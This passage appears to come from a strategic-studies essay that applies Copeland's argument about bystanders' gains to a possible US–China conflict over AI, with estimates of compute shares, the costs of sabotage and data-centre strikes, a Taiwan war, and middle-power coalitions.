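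Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the Ussuri river in March 1969 and in Xinjiang in August. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Soviet officials were also sounding out communist parties in Europe.

President Nixon had told his advisers a few days earlier that it would be against American interests to let the Soviet Union smash China. Washington's public answer, given by Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson on 5 September, was milder. He said the United States would not exploit the quarrel but would be deeply concerned if it grew into a massive breach of peace. Moscow could not take this as consent or count on American indifference.

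Nixon's reasoning differs from Copeland's picture of a bystander that grows stronger by waiting. The United States might have gained from a long, destructive war between its two rivals, but Nixon was more worried that one of them would win outright. Like Simmel's third party, the United States was already gaining from their hostility without a war. Fear of the Soviet Union helped persuade Chinese leaders to receive Nixon in Beijing in 1972.

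It is hard to say whether the American answer restrained Moscow. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the leadership was divided and that reports of a strong American reaction helped hold it back. Michael Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) treats the threats mainly as a way to force China to negotiate. The threats continued after Richardson's speech and largely stopped once China agreed to talks in October. A government that only wanted talks might still have asked Davydov's question, because a rumour that Moscow was consulting Washington would frighten Beijing. The two explanations are compatible, and either way Soviet leaders thought it worth finding out how the Americans would react.

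### Nuclear forces for a second rival

Planners of nuclear war have worried about third powers, since a country that uses most of its weapons on one enemy may have too few left for another. The first integrated American war plan, which took effect in 1961, included targets in China even if China had taken no part in the war. David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected that a plan that killed millions of Chinese when it was not their war was not a good plan. Planners saw China and the Soviet Union as a single bloc, but the effect was that China could not gain by staying out.

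Later plans were more selective. In 1974 Nixon ordered the armed forces to keep a reserve that could survive a major nuclear exchange and then protect the country or coerce others. Such a reserve limits what any third power can gain from a war, because a country that kept one would still be dangerous to attack.

China's growing arsenal has revived the subject. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads in 2024 and expected it to have over 1,000 by 2030. The Biden administration's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) warned that by the 2030s the United States would for the first time face two major nuclear powers as competitors, and that one might exploit an American war with the other. In October 2023 a commission appointed by Congress concluded that American forces must account for the possibility of combined aggression by Russia and China.

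Until it expired in February 2026, the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. If the United States had 1,550 and fired two at each of the roughly 320 missile silos that China has recently built, it would have 910 left, and Russia, with 1,550, would have 1.7 times as many. Planners who want to be able to destroy Russia's missiles too would consider 910 too few.

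In *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia* (2023), Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter argued that the supposed shortage of US warheads comes from the aim of destroying enemy nuclear forces, which they would give up. In their view, the United States can deter an attack if it is able to inflict unacceptable damage afterwards, and a few hundred surviving warheads can do that however many Russia has. Using up weapons against one rival would therefore give the other no useful advantage as long as enough remained.

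Supporters of a larger force answer that threats against cities may not be credible, and that allies will doubt a guarantee that depends on such threats. But if the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States and China combined, both can succeed only if China has none. If all three powers reason this way, they will keep building warheads.

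## How the form of a US–China conflict over AI changes the cost

Most past wars were about territory or influence that already existed. A conflict between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI) might instead begin with a fear that one side will soon build systems that let it dominate the other. It could also take forms that would weaken the attacker far less than a major war, and Copeland's two reasons for restraint apply much less to such attacks.

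### The fear of a decisive strategic advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people. A state that had such systems well before anyone else might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others combined. The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also requires that the state be able to keep this position indefinitely.

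A state with such an advantage would need some protection against nuclear retaliation. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the possibilities that worry analysts. AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles so its owner could destroy them first, or design an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Patell and Guest also doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, but point out that foreign governments may act out of fear of one anyway.

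AI could also weaken a state in several ways at once. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that AI changes the demographic, economic and political capacities that power comes from. In Copeland's terms, a state that fell far behind in AI might lose economic as well as military power, and would then have little hope of recovering.

To see when this fear would justify an attack, suppose that a stake is worth 100. Each side can expect 50 as long as neither dominates, and a side gets nothing once its rival has a decisive strategic advantage. Let p be the probability that the rival's project would bring it that advantage, s the probability that an attack would prevent this, and c the cost of the attack to the attacker. Attacking is better than waiting if

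50 × p × s > c.

A leader who puts p at 20% and s at 50% should attack only if attacking costs less than 5. That might allow sabotage but rules out almost any war. On these assumptions, a war that costs 50 or more is never worth starting, however certain the danger. But some leaders may consider domination much worse than getting nothing. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials in an AI race might reason like Cold War officials who thought losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war.

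### Whether states would attack

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued in 2025 that states would sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, to bombing data centres. They think sabotage is easy enough that the standoff already exists, and that the threat of sabotage can deter states from seeking sole control.

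Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, are much more doubtful. They worked through three scenarios and judged the absolute probability of war to be low, though they found that states were more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One likely reason is that a state with AGI knows the technology works and may hope it will limit retaliation.

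*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a version of their study that Clark (2025) describes in *Import AI 430*, lists four factors that affect the decision: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost and how inevitable a conflict seems. The first three correspond roughly to p, s and c. If AI spreads only slowly into the economy and the armed forces, p falls, because a state that is behind still has time to catch up. Dispersed and hardened data centres lower s and raise c.

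Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the researchers think leaders might still risk nuclear war, as American leaders did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The danger would be greatest if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

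These positions differ mainly over what leaders will believe. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that, in RAND exercises simulating the arrival of AGI, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted the US government to respond more aggressively. Patell and Guest list beliefs that would make an attack less likely. A rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. It may also expect any American lead to be temporary. Each of these beliefs reduces what the rival expects an attack to achieve, without changing the attack's cost.

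### From export controls to nuclear war

**Export controls.** Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. This costs American firms sales. Nvidia, the largest seller, sold about $17 billion worth of products to China in the year to January 2025, about 0.06% of American output. China loses compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. It has retaliated by limiting exports of rare earth metals, which forced some carmakers to pause production in 2025.

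Bystanders can gain sales from both sides, as third countries did in the trade war of 2018–19, but these gains shift relative power only slightly. Countries do not form military coalitions over licensing rules, though the United States does need others to join its export controls because some of the suppliers are foreign. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened these controls, for example by allowing Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions, and they doubt that either government is consistently racing.

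Cyber sabotage could corrupt training data, damage cooling systems or introduce errors that make a model worse. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within months. Sabotaging an AI project might also only delay it, since developers keep copies of their work. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

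In a conflict limited to cyberattacks, neither side loses much, so bystanders gain almost nothing and may even lose. NotPetya, Russian malware aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies around the world in 2017 and did more than $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. An opposing coalition is unlikely while nobody can prove who was responsible. Several governments did blame Russia for NotPetya, but they responded with statements and sanctions.

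An AI data centre that draws a gigawatt of power costs very roughly $40 billion to build and equip. Strikes that destroyed ten of them would cost the United States about $400 billion, or a little over 1% of a year's output. A bystander's output would rise by about the same proportion relative to America's.

Third parties' gain could be much larger when measured in compute. Suppose one side has 60 units of compute, the other has 20 and the rest of the world has 20. If strikes destroy half of what the two rivals have, the rest of the world's share rises from 20% to 33%. Bystanders with no compute gain nothing by this measure. If AI matters as much to power as the attacker believes, compute is probably the better measure, so an attacker that fears its rival's AI should also worry more about third-party gain.

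Strikes would also be difficult. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But some data centres are in third countries. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Attacking such targets may avoid the rival's own territory, but it gives the host country a reason to join the other side. An attack on American soil could bring in allies bound by treaty to help, while China has few such allies.

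**War over Taiwan.** Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would raise the chance of a crisis there becoming a war. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that such a war would reduce output in its first year by about 17% in China, 7% in the United States and 10% worldwide. These figures imply that countries other than China, Taiwan and the United States would lose between 9% and 10% of their output. On average, their economies would therefore become about 9% larger relative to China's but 3% smaller relative to that of the United States.

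This is a serious exception to Copeland's argument, because bystanders depend so much on Taiwanese chips and Asian trade that a war could hurt them more than it hurts one of the belligerents. A country that stayed out could still gain militarily relative to both sides, even while its economy shrank, because it would keep its fleet. In most of the wargames that the Center for Strategic and International Studies published in 2023, the United States lost two aircraft carriers and between 10 and 20 other large warships within weeks, and China's navy fared far worse. But few powerful neighbours would be likely to stay out. American forces would depend on bases in Japan, and China might attack those bases.

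**Nuclear war.** Both sides could lose most of what they have in a nuclear war. A bystander would then gain more, relative to them, than from any other form of conflict, which is why war planners have sometimes kept weapons in reserve for a third power. But the gain might be worth very little. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that smoke from a war between the United States and Russia could cool the climate enough to cause more than five billion deaths from famine, mostly in countries that took no part. A war between the United States and China would involve fewer weapons, and scientists disagree about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. The threat of an opposing coalition would matter mainly before the war, because there would be little time to form one afterwards.

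| Form of conflict | Losses to the two rivals | Third-party gain | Chance of an opposing coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Well under 1% of output for the side that imposes them; slower AI progress for the target | Small | Very low |
| Cyber sabotage | Small, mostly delay to the target | Close to none, and possibly a loss | Low while the attacker stays hidden |
| Strikes on data centres | About 1% of output, but possibly much of their compute | Small in output, large in compute | Substantial, especially if the target has allies |
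| War over Taiwan | About 7% of output for the United States and 17% for China, plus many ships and aircraft | In output, only relative to China; in military strength, relative to both | High, because allies are close to the fighting |
| Nuclear war | Possibly most of what each has | Very large in relative terms, but bystanders may also face famine | Too late to matter once the war begins |

The percentages describe particular scenarios and are not forecasts. The ranking also depends on each conflict staying within its category.

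### Why cheap attacks escape much of the restraint

By the earlier rule, eliminating a rival that would have grown by a factor g is worth losing up to 1 − 1/g of one's own strength. If an attack uses up 1% of a state's strength, preventing growth of just over 1% justifies it. A state can therefore ignore third-party gain when it chooses export controls or sabotage, and the other powers have little reason to unite against it. It also does not need to be much stronger than its rival, since even a weaker state can plant malware in a stronger one's data centre.

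Attacks that bring the attacker smaller losses usually achieve less, which partly offsets this. If sabotage has only a 10% chance of stopping the project instead of 50%, the leader in the earlier example, who puts p at 20%, should accept a loss of no more than 1 to attempt it. An attacker can try again, however.

The risk of escalation is the larger limit on sabotage. Suppose an act of sabotage costs the attacker 1 but has a 5% chance of leading to a war that would cost it 60. The expected cost is 1 + 0.05 × 60 = 4, still below 5, the most that an attack with an even chance of success is worth. At a 10% risk of escalation, the expected cost is 7 and the sabotage is no longer worthwhile. The 60 should include whatever other powers would gain from a war and any harm a coalition would do. Third powers can therefore still discourage sabotage, but only as far as the attacker expects it to escalate.

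This gives some support to both Hendrycks and Burdette. States could sabotage each other's AI projects fairly often and still almost never fight a war over them. But the threat of sabotage may not deter a state from continuing its project if attacks only delay it, and threatening something worse is less credible because carrying out the threat would hurt the attacker much more.

### Whether a decisive strategic advantage cancels third-party gains

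Copeland's argument about bystanders' gains may not hold for a state that expects victory to give it a decisive strategic advantage, because even a badly weakened victor could then soon overpower everyone who had stayed out. But the argument still applies to a state that attacks only to stop its rival from gaining that advantage. If the attack succeeds, nobody has the advantage and the bystanders have gained ground as usual. The attacker may still prefer this to its rival's dominance. By the rule above, it could accept losing up to 90% of its strength if its rival would otherwise grow tenfold.

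If A in the earlier example is the state that expects the AI advantage, it has 50 units left after destroying B and losing half its own force, against 300 for the three bystanders. AI would have to multiply A's strength more than sixfold relative to theirs before A could beat them together. If A's strength doubled every year and theirs did not change, this would take about two years and seven months. If theirs also grew, by half each year, it would take more than six years. Each bystander would start out twice as strong as A and have reason to attack before A overtook it.

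**The lead must compound.** Supporters of this premise expect AI to speed up AI research, so that whoever is ahead also improves faster. Even that may not be enough to widen a lead. Suppose that each side's AI strength x grows according to

dx/dt = k·xᵝ,

where k is the same for both. If β is 1, both grow exponentially and a lead of two to one stays two to one. If β is 1.5, the lead will have widened to almost six to one by the time the weaker side has grown fourfold. If β is 0.5, it will have shrunk to about 1.5 to one.

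A decisive strategic advantage through compounding alone therefore requires β to be greater than 1, and nobody knows its value. Rendall and colleagues think the large role of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of such feedback. They also cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. A war could weaken the effect, since an attacker that loses data centres in the fighting has less AI strength to compound.

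The advantage must also last long enough to use before the defeated rival or any bystander catches up. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think that espionage would make any lead short-lived. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that American projects are probably not secure enough to keep China from following their technical progress. A capable bystander might be able to follow it too. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a competitive national AI strategy. If so, a country that took the lead by neglecting them might not keep it.

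A victor might prevent bystanders from catching up in AI by controlling the supply of advanced chips, which would be easier if the war left it in charge of the factories. If the war destroyed them, everyone would have to rebuild, and the victor, with its economy exhausted, might not be the fastest. Some bystanders may not need to catch up, because a country with missile submarines that the victor cannot find could still deter it, even from far behind in AI.

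**Leaders must see the advantage coming** for its prospect to give them a sound reason to discount third-party gain. Unlike planes or missiles, AI is difficult to count, and Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of its capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. According to the RAND essay on stability, there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Leaders may also disagree about which technology will lead to the advantage. IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will scale up to superintelligence.

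If an attacker waits until it can be confident that its lead is decisive, the bystanders may be able to see the lead too. Attacking earlier can surprise them, but the attacker would be relying on technology that may not work as it hopes.

If a leader gave each of the three premises an even chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all three held would be one in eight. They are probably not independent, since fast compounding would also make catching up harder, so the chance could be higher. It would still have to be very high to justify ignoring the bystanders. Even so, a leader who wants a war may find each premise easy to believe.

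### Why the same fear could strengthen a coalition

Bystanders have more reason to prevent a victory that would give one side a decisive strategic advantage. For them, such an advantage would be like one state holding more than half of all resources in the model of Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, where no state knowingly helps another reach that share. The more widely people believe that victory would bring this advantage, the more likely a coalition to prevent it should be.

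Such a coalition would restrain some attackers more than others. In the earlier example, war was worth 60 − 50q to the attacker, where q is the probability that a coalition forms. Suppose that the state ahead in AI could keep 50 by waiting. If its bid for dominance raised q from 10% to 50%, war would be worth 35 instead of 55, and the state should wait. But if a state expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage, waiting may be worth only 5. It should attack even if a coalition is certain, since war would still be worth 10. Coalitions should therefore do most to prevent wars to preserve a monopoly, the kind that Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more likely.

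The coalition might not oppose whoever attacks first. Bystanders that fear one state controlling superintelligence could be relieved if another state damaged its data centres, and some might quietly help. This would make sabotaging the leading country safer than Copeland's argument suggests. The leader's allies would find it harder to stand aside, even if its lead worried them.

Bystanders may also respond too late. Other great powers seldom united against the leading sea power, and a lead in AI may at first look more like Britain's lead in trade and shipping than like an army at the border. Some bystanders will depend on the leader's AI services or hope to share the benefits, and by the time they decide to oppose the leader, it may already be able to defeat all of them combined.

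The country leading in AI could weaken both its rival's motive to attack and the bystanders' motive to unite against it by making its restraint credible. Patell and Guest suggest public promises, internal rules on how the government may use powerful AI, and technical measures that would make it very hard to threaten another country's survival. They acknowledge that a state may find its promises easier to break once it has gained enormous power, and that its leaders or their aims may change. They think restraint is easier to demonstrate while others are still unsure what AI will make possible, so the best time for such measures may be before anyone has a clear lead.

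## Bystander states in a US–China conflict over AI

The bystander states that could most affect a US–China conflict are Russia, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the members of the European Union, Britain and the Gulf states. Copeland's argument concerns great powers, and only Russia clearly counts as one, because of its nuclear arms. None of the others could do much alone in a war against the United States or China, so a victor has less to fear from their gains than Germany had from its neighbours' gains in 1914. But several make things that neither side can easily develop advanced AI without.

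### What the bystanders hold

| Bystander | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 4,300 nuclear warheads; oil and gas | Few advanced chips |
| India | About 180 warheads; 1.4 billion people and many software engineers | No leading chip plants; little compute |
| Japan | Chip materials and chipmaking equipment; robotics | No nuclear arms; imports most of its energy |
| South Korea | Most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | No nuclear arms; imports most of its energy |
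| Taiwan | Plants that make almost every leading AI chip | Within range of Chinese missiles; imports almost all its energy |
| EU states | The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips; about 290 French warheads | Little compute; slow joint decisions |
| Britain | About 225 warheads; strong AI research | No frontier AI models of its own |
| Gulf states | Cheap energy; large state investment funds | No chip industry; exposed to missiles and drones |

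The warhead figures are estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for the start of 2025.

Compute is much more concentrated than nuclear arms. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's AI chips. In October 2026, *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China. The remaining 18% would be roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, spread over the rest of the world.

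China's share may be understated. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because the data cover only verified systems. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That estimate covers only chips that physically reach China, but Chinese firms can also rent computing time abroad. Some of the compute in bystander countries may therefore be used by one of the rivals.

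The United States probably controls much of the AI compute in bystander states. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they build data centres abroad as well as at home. A host government could seize one of these buildings in a war, but it would still need American software, spare parts and new chips.

Bystander states have much less money to spend on AI than American companies. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) reports that Gulf state funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) forecasts that five American companies will spend perhaps $700 billion in 2026, about thirty times as much. The gap in notable models is narrower. South Korea's science ministry counted eight from Korea in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

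### How much compute the bystanders would gain

In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. If the shares are 75%, 15% and 10% for everyone else, a conflict that destroys half of the two rivals' compute leaves them with 37.5 and 7.5, and raises the bystanders' share only from 10% to 18%. With Epoch AI's newer shares of 72%, 10% and 18%, the same conflict raises it from 18% to 31%. The results differ at least partly because Epoch AI went from counting large clusters to counting chips wherever they went.

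Most of the bystanders' gain would come from damage to American data centres. Their share of compute would rise from 18% to 19% if China alone lost half of its compute, but to 28% if the United States alone lost half. An American attack that China could not answer would therefore barely weaken the United States relative to the bystanders. Third-party gains in compute give American leaders little reason for restraint unless they expect China to hit back.

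Even if bystanders together held 31% of the world's compute, no single one would become a rival. A bystander that held 4 of the 18 units would end up with 7% of the world's compute, and the United States would still have nine times as much. If half of the compute on bystanders' territory were under American control, the share that bystanders controlled would rise only from 9% to 15%.

These figures are for the day after the attack. Stanford HAI finds that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate it doubles about every seven months. In a long war, new chips would soon matter more than the ones destroyed at the start. The table assumes the chip plants survive and make as many chips in the following year as they would have in peacetime.

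| Situation | United States | China | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conflict | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Rivals lose half of their compute | 61% | 8% | 31% |
| One year later, with new chips divided as before | 70% | 10% | 21% |
| One year later, with all new chips going to the United States | 92% | 2% | 6% |

Most of the bystanders' gain would disappear within a year, and if the United States could take the whole supply, they would be far worse off than before the war. The last row is an extreme case, because the plants are mostly in Taiwan and the companies that equip them are mostly in Japan, Europe and the United States. But a country at war would at least try to put its own orders first.

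If the war destroyed the plants, the shares would stay near 61%, 8% and 31% until someone rebuilt the plants. The bystanders' relative gain would then last, but after a year they would still have 18 units, instead of the 59 that normal growth would have given them. Bystanders that expect this will want to prevent the war even though it would raise their share.

The spread of AI models would make these shares less important. Companies can train a model once and copy it cheaply, and Brookings notes that Chinese models close to the frontier are available at very low cost with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Bystanders could keep using these models even if the data centres that trained them were destroyed. They would need chips to run them, but far fewer than to train the next generation. If bystanders already had good models, a war between the leaders would bring them little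 extra capability. But each leader would have less reason to start one, since it would have a smaller lead to fear from its rival.

### What a war over Taiwan would cost

The earlier calculation for a war over Taiwan used a 2024 estimate by Bloomberg Economics. A newer estimate, published in February by Insurance Journal (2026), is a first-year loss of $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world output. China's estimated loss falls from about 17% to 11%, while the American loss is almost unchanged at 6.6%. The last two columns of the table show how much each economy would grow or shrink relative to the United States and China.

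| Economy | Change in output in the first year | Relative to China | Relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −6.1% | +6% | +1% |
| United States | −6.6% | +5% | – |
| India | −8% | +3% | −1% |
| European Union | −10.9% | 0% | −5% |
| China | −11% | – | −5% |
| Japan | −14.7% | −4% | −9% |
| South Korea | −23% | −13% | −18% |
| Taiwan | −40% | −33% | −36% |

None of the bystanders in the table gains much on the United States, and only Britain and India gain noticeably on China. Japan and South Korea, which have the most to offer in chipmaking, would lose more than either great power even if they stayed out of the fighting. In terms of output, then, the newer estimate supports Copeland's second reason for restraint even less than the older one did. The bystanders most likely to gain militarily are India, which has fought China over their disputed border and would face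 a Chinese army that had lost many of its best weapons, and Russia, which would still have all of its nuclear forces.

The economists' estimate combines the damage from chip shortages, lost trade and falling financial markets. Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, and the economists assume that chip-using industries shrink in line with the supply. In their scenario, production outside China falls by 75% for advanced electronics and by 65% for other chip-using industries. China keeps its own older types of chip at home, so its factories face a shortfall of only 30%. Trade between the United States and China stops, while American allies and China put 50% tariffs on each other's goods.

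A bystander would lose something by taking a side, but the large losses in East Asia come mainly from geography and electronics. The model counts Britain, but not India, as an American ally, yet Britain loses less than India.

The estimate could easily be too high or too low. Stockpiles of chips would reduce the loss, but if all chip-dependent production stopped, world output would fall by more than 15%. The economists also assume that the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific, that neither side strikes the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. They model a one-year war, though a few months seems plausible to them.

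RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* argues that the countries best able to withstand the loss of Taiwan's chips have an advantage in strategic competition. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip supply shock as the United States. If so, the United States could suffer less than China and most US allies, and its leaders might be more willing than their allies to consider war. However, officials and business representatives in a RAND exercise found no good short-term responses to such a disruption.

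### Two blocs and the states between them

The United States and China have each begun to organise other states around AI. Pax Silica, an American-led group, aims to secure AI supply chains and implicitly targets China. Brookings counts 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and India. China initiated the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which offers its 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, a say in setting AI standards.

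Neither group commits its members to fight. China has few treaty allies and the United States has many, and the Chinese-backed group does little to change that. Russia is its only founder that is clearly a great power, and Russia has not promised to defend China. Copeland's first reason for restraint therefore applies more strongly to China than to the United States. But China also has more reason to fear falling behind, because it has far less compute.

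A coalition against the United States might also be too weak. In the model of Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, a state with more than half of all resources cannot be beaten, and the United States holds 72% of AI compute. If only compute counted, the United States would have to lose more than 61% of its compute, while the others lost none, before they could together match it. But it has only about a quarter of the world's output, and it is not the only state with a large nuclear arsenal. A coalition would have to act before the US lead in compute became a lead in other resources too.

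Many states would prefer not to choose between the United States and China. *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, an Associated Press report published by Business Standard in October 2026, quotes former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova as saying that "everyone is hedging". Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and three weeks later to Shanghai to found the Chinese-backed organisation. The country has cheap electricity and minerals that AI hardware needs. It signed a deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, and Kazakh officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

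Indonesia, which has nickel and copper, has joined the Chinese-backed organisation and wants to work with both sides. Singapore is considering joining. A Saudi company runs a platform on an open Chinese model and has a deal for American chips. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, thinks even Japan, which is close to Washington on security, is unlikely to reject cheap Chinese models for less sensitive uses.

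Bystander states, like Simmel's third party, profit from tension between the rivals. They would lose from a war, so they have good reason to help keep the peace. But they are also unlikely to join a coalition against an attacker, so a leader planning limited sabotage could reasonably expect most of them to stay out.

Bystander states may have less room to hedge. The US State Department has said that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while they take a substantial part in rival initiatives. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains why this pressure could grow. A government that expects AI to bring a decisive military advantage will guard its best systems from third parties as well as from its rival. That expectation would therefore make it harder for other countries to stay neutral, in addition to making an attack more tempting.

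Chatham House, a London think tank, sees benefits in choosing one side, such as quick access to the best technology at little cost. The drawback is that a state has little room to manoeuvre if its patron's priorities change.

### Bargaining power and joint action

In June 2026 the US government briefly cut off foreign access to the AI company Anthropic's most capable models, less than two weeks after Anthropic had offered one of them to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) uses the episode to show how heavily much of the world depends on Washington. A "middle power" here means a state with considerable resources that cannot match the United States or China.

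Winter-Levy sorts possible futures by how fast the best AI improves and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. One or a few companies build systems that nobody else can easily copy, and the US government has the means and the motive to restrict them. Judging by their names, the other three scenarios seem to be fast progress with a small gap ("Transform or Die"), slow progress with a large gap ("Tiered Access") and slow progress with a small gap ("Adopt for Advantage").

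Chokepoint World comes closest to the conditions for a preventive war over AI. China and the bystander states would both have the most reason to fear a decisive US strategic advantage, but the bystanders would be least able to respond, since they would be using whatever AI Washington allowed them. Where the gap in AI capability is small, an attack on the leader's data centres would achieve little, because similar models would be running elsewhere.

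Winter-Levy recommends that governments look for a position in the AI supply chain that others cannot do without, which would be useful in almost every future. For example, if Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands (where the most advanced lithography machines come from) cut off the United States, and it had no other source of chips, its compute would stay at 72 units for a year instead of rising to 238.

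They would suffer heavily for it, however. The United States could withhold chips, models, cloud services and military protection, and a belligerent might seize or destroy a plant that its enemy depended on. Taiwan's plants give it bargaining power but also make its fate more important to both rivals. Brookings therefore argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should let mutual dependence restrain all sides rather than use their suppliers to apply pressure, which would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. This may work in peacetime, but a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage is unlikely to worry much about supply contracts.

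The Brookings proposal calls for middle powers to pool work that needs scale, such as large training runs, compute and testing, and keep control of applications at home. It suggests starting with Noetra, a Japanese project that builds AI for robots and industry with money from 44 companies and organisations. Japan and South Korea would lead, and Europe would bring money and a large market. Members would get access in proportion to what they contributed, to discourage free-riding. A supermajority would take the main decisions, so that no single state could block them. Governments would promise to buy what the project produces. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services, so even a small share would give the project reliable demand.

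The money available so far is far less than the several hundred billion dollars over several years that Brookings thinks a credible effort would take. The EU plans to build up to seven very large computing centres with at most €10 billion in public money, and it hopes investors will add €20 billion. At the earlier estimate of about $40 billion per gigawatt, the full €30 billion would pay for less than one gigawatt. The first of these centres should open around mid-2028. Noetra's cluster will run on 27,500 American-designed chips. Airbus, an earlier European project, succeeded with binding orders and one company responsible for delivery. Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud, had neither and never produced a competitor to the American firms.

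Smaller efforts may be easier. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) finds that middle powers did better in past cyber crises when they cooperated. Forethought, a research group, suggests that middle powers host data centres for AI companies in return for guaranteed access, which would also give the companies a reason to lobby Washington on their behalf. But hosting brings risks, as the Iranian attack on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed. Gupta's *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (2026) points out that those facilities served customers across the world's political divisions. Gupta also doubts that middle powers can escape dependence by building their own military AI, since it would still need foreign chips, models and cloud services. A bystander that gained from a US–China conflict might therefore be unable to use its gains without foreign permission.

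None of these plans would create an opposing coalition in Copeland's sense. They might make bystanders independent enough to refuse a leader's demands, but an attacker deciding this year or next would not need to consider the plans.

### Wars that begin among smaller states

Bystander states can restrain the great powers or profit from their conflict. They may also draw the great powers into conflict. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines how wars among smaller states, civil wars and proxy wars could lead to war between great powers as AI improves.

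Small wars can lead to conflict between great powers most directly when two of them back opposing sides and escalate. India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time, and six outside states are involved in Sudan's civil war. Kempkey and colleagues also describe a slower process, in which many small wars spoil relations between the great powers, for instance because disinformation makes it harder to tell what is happening in a crisis. Small wars also let states try out military AI, and each success pushes rivals to speed up their own efforts. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946.

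They express the direct route as a product:

P = (number of smaller wars) × (share that draw in great powers on opposing sides) × (share of those that escalate) × (1 − share of escalations that the powers defuse).

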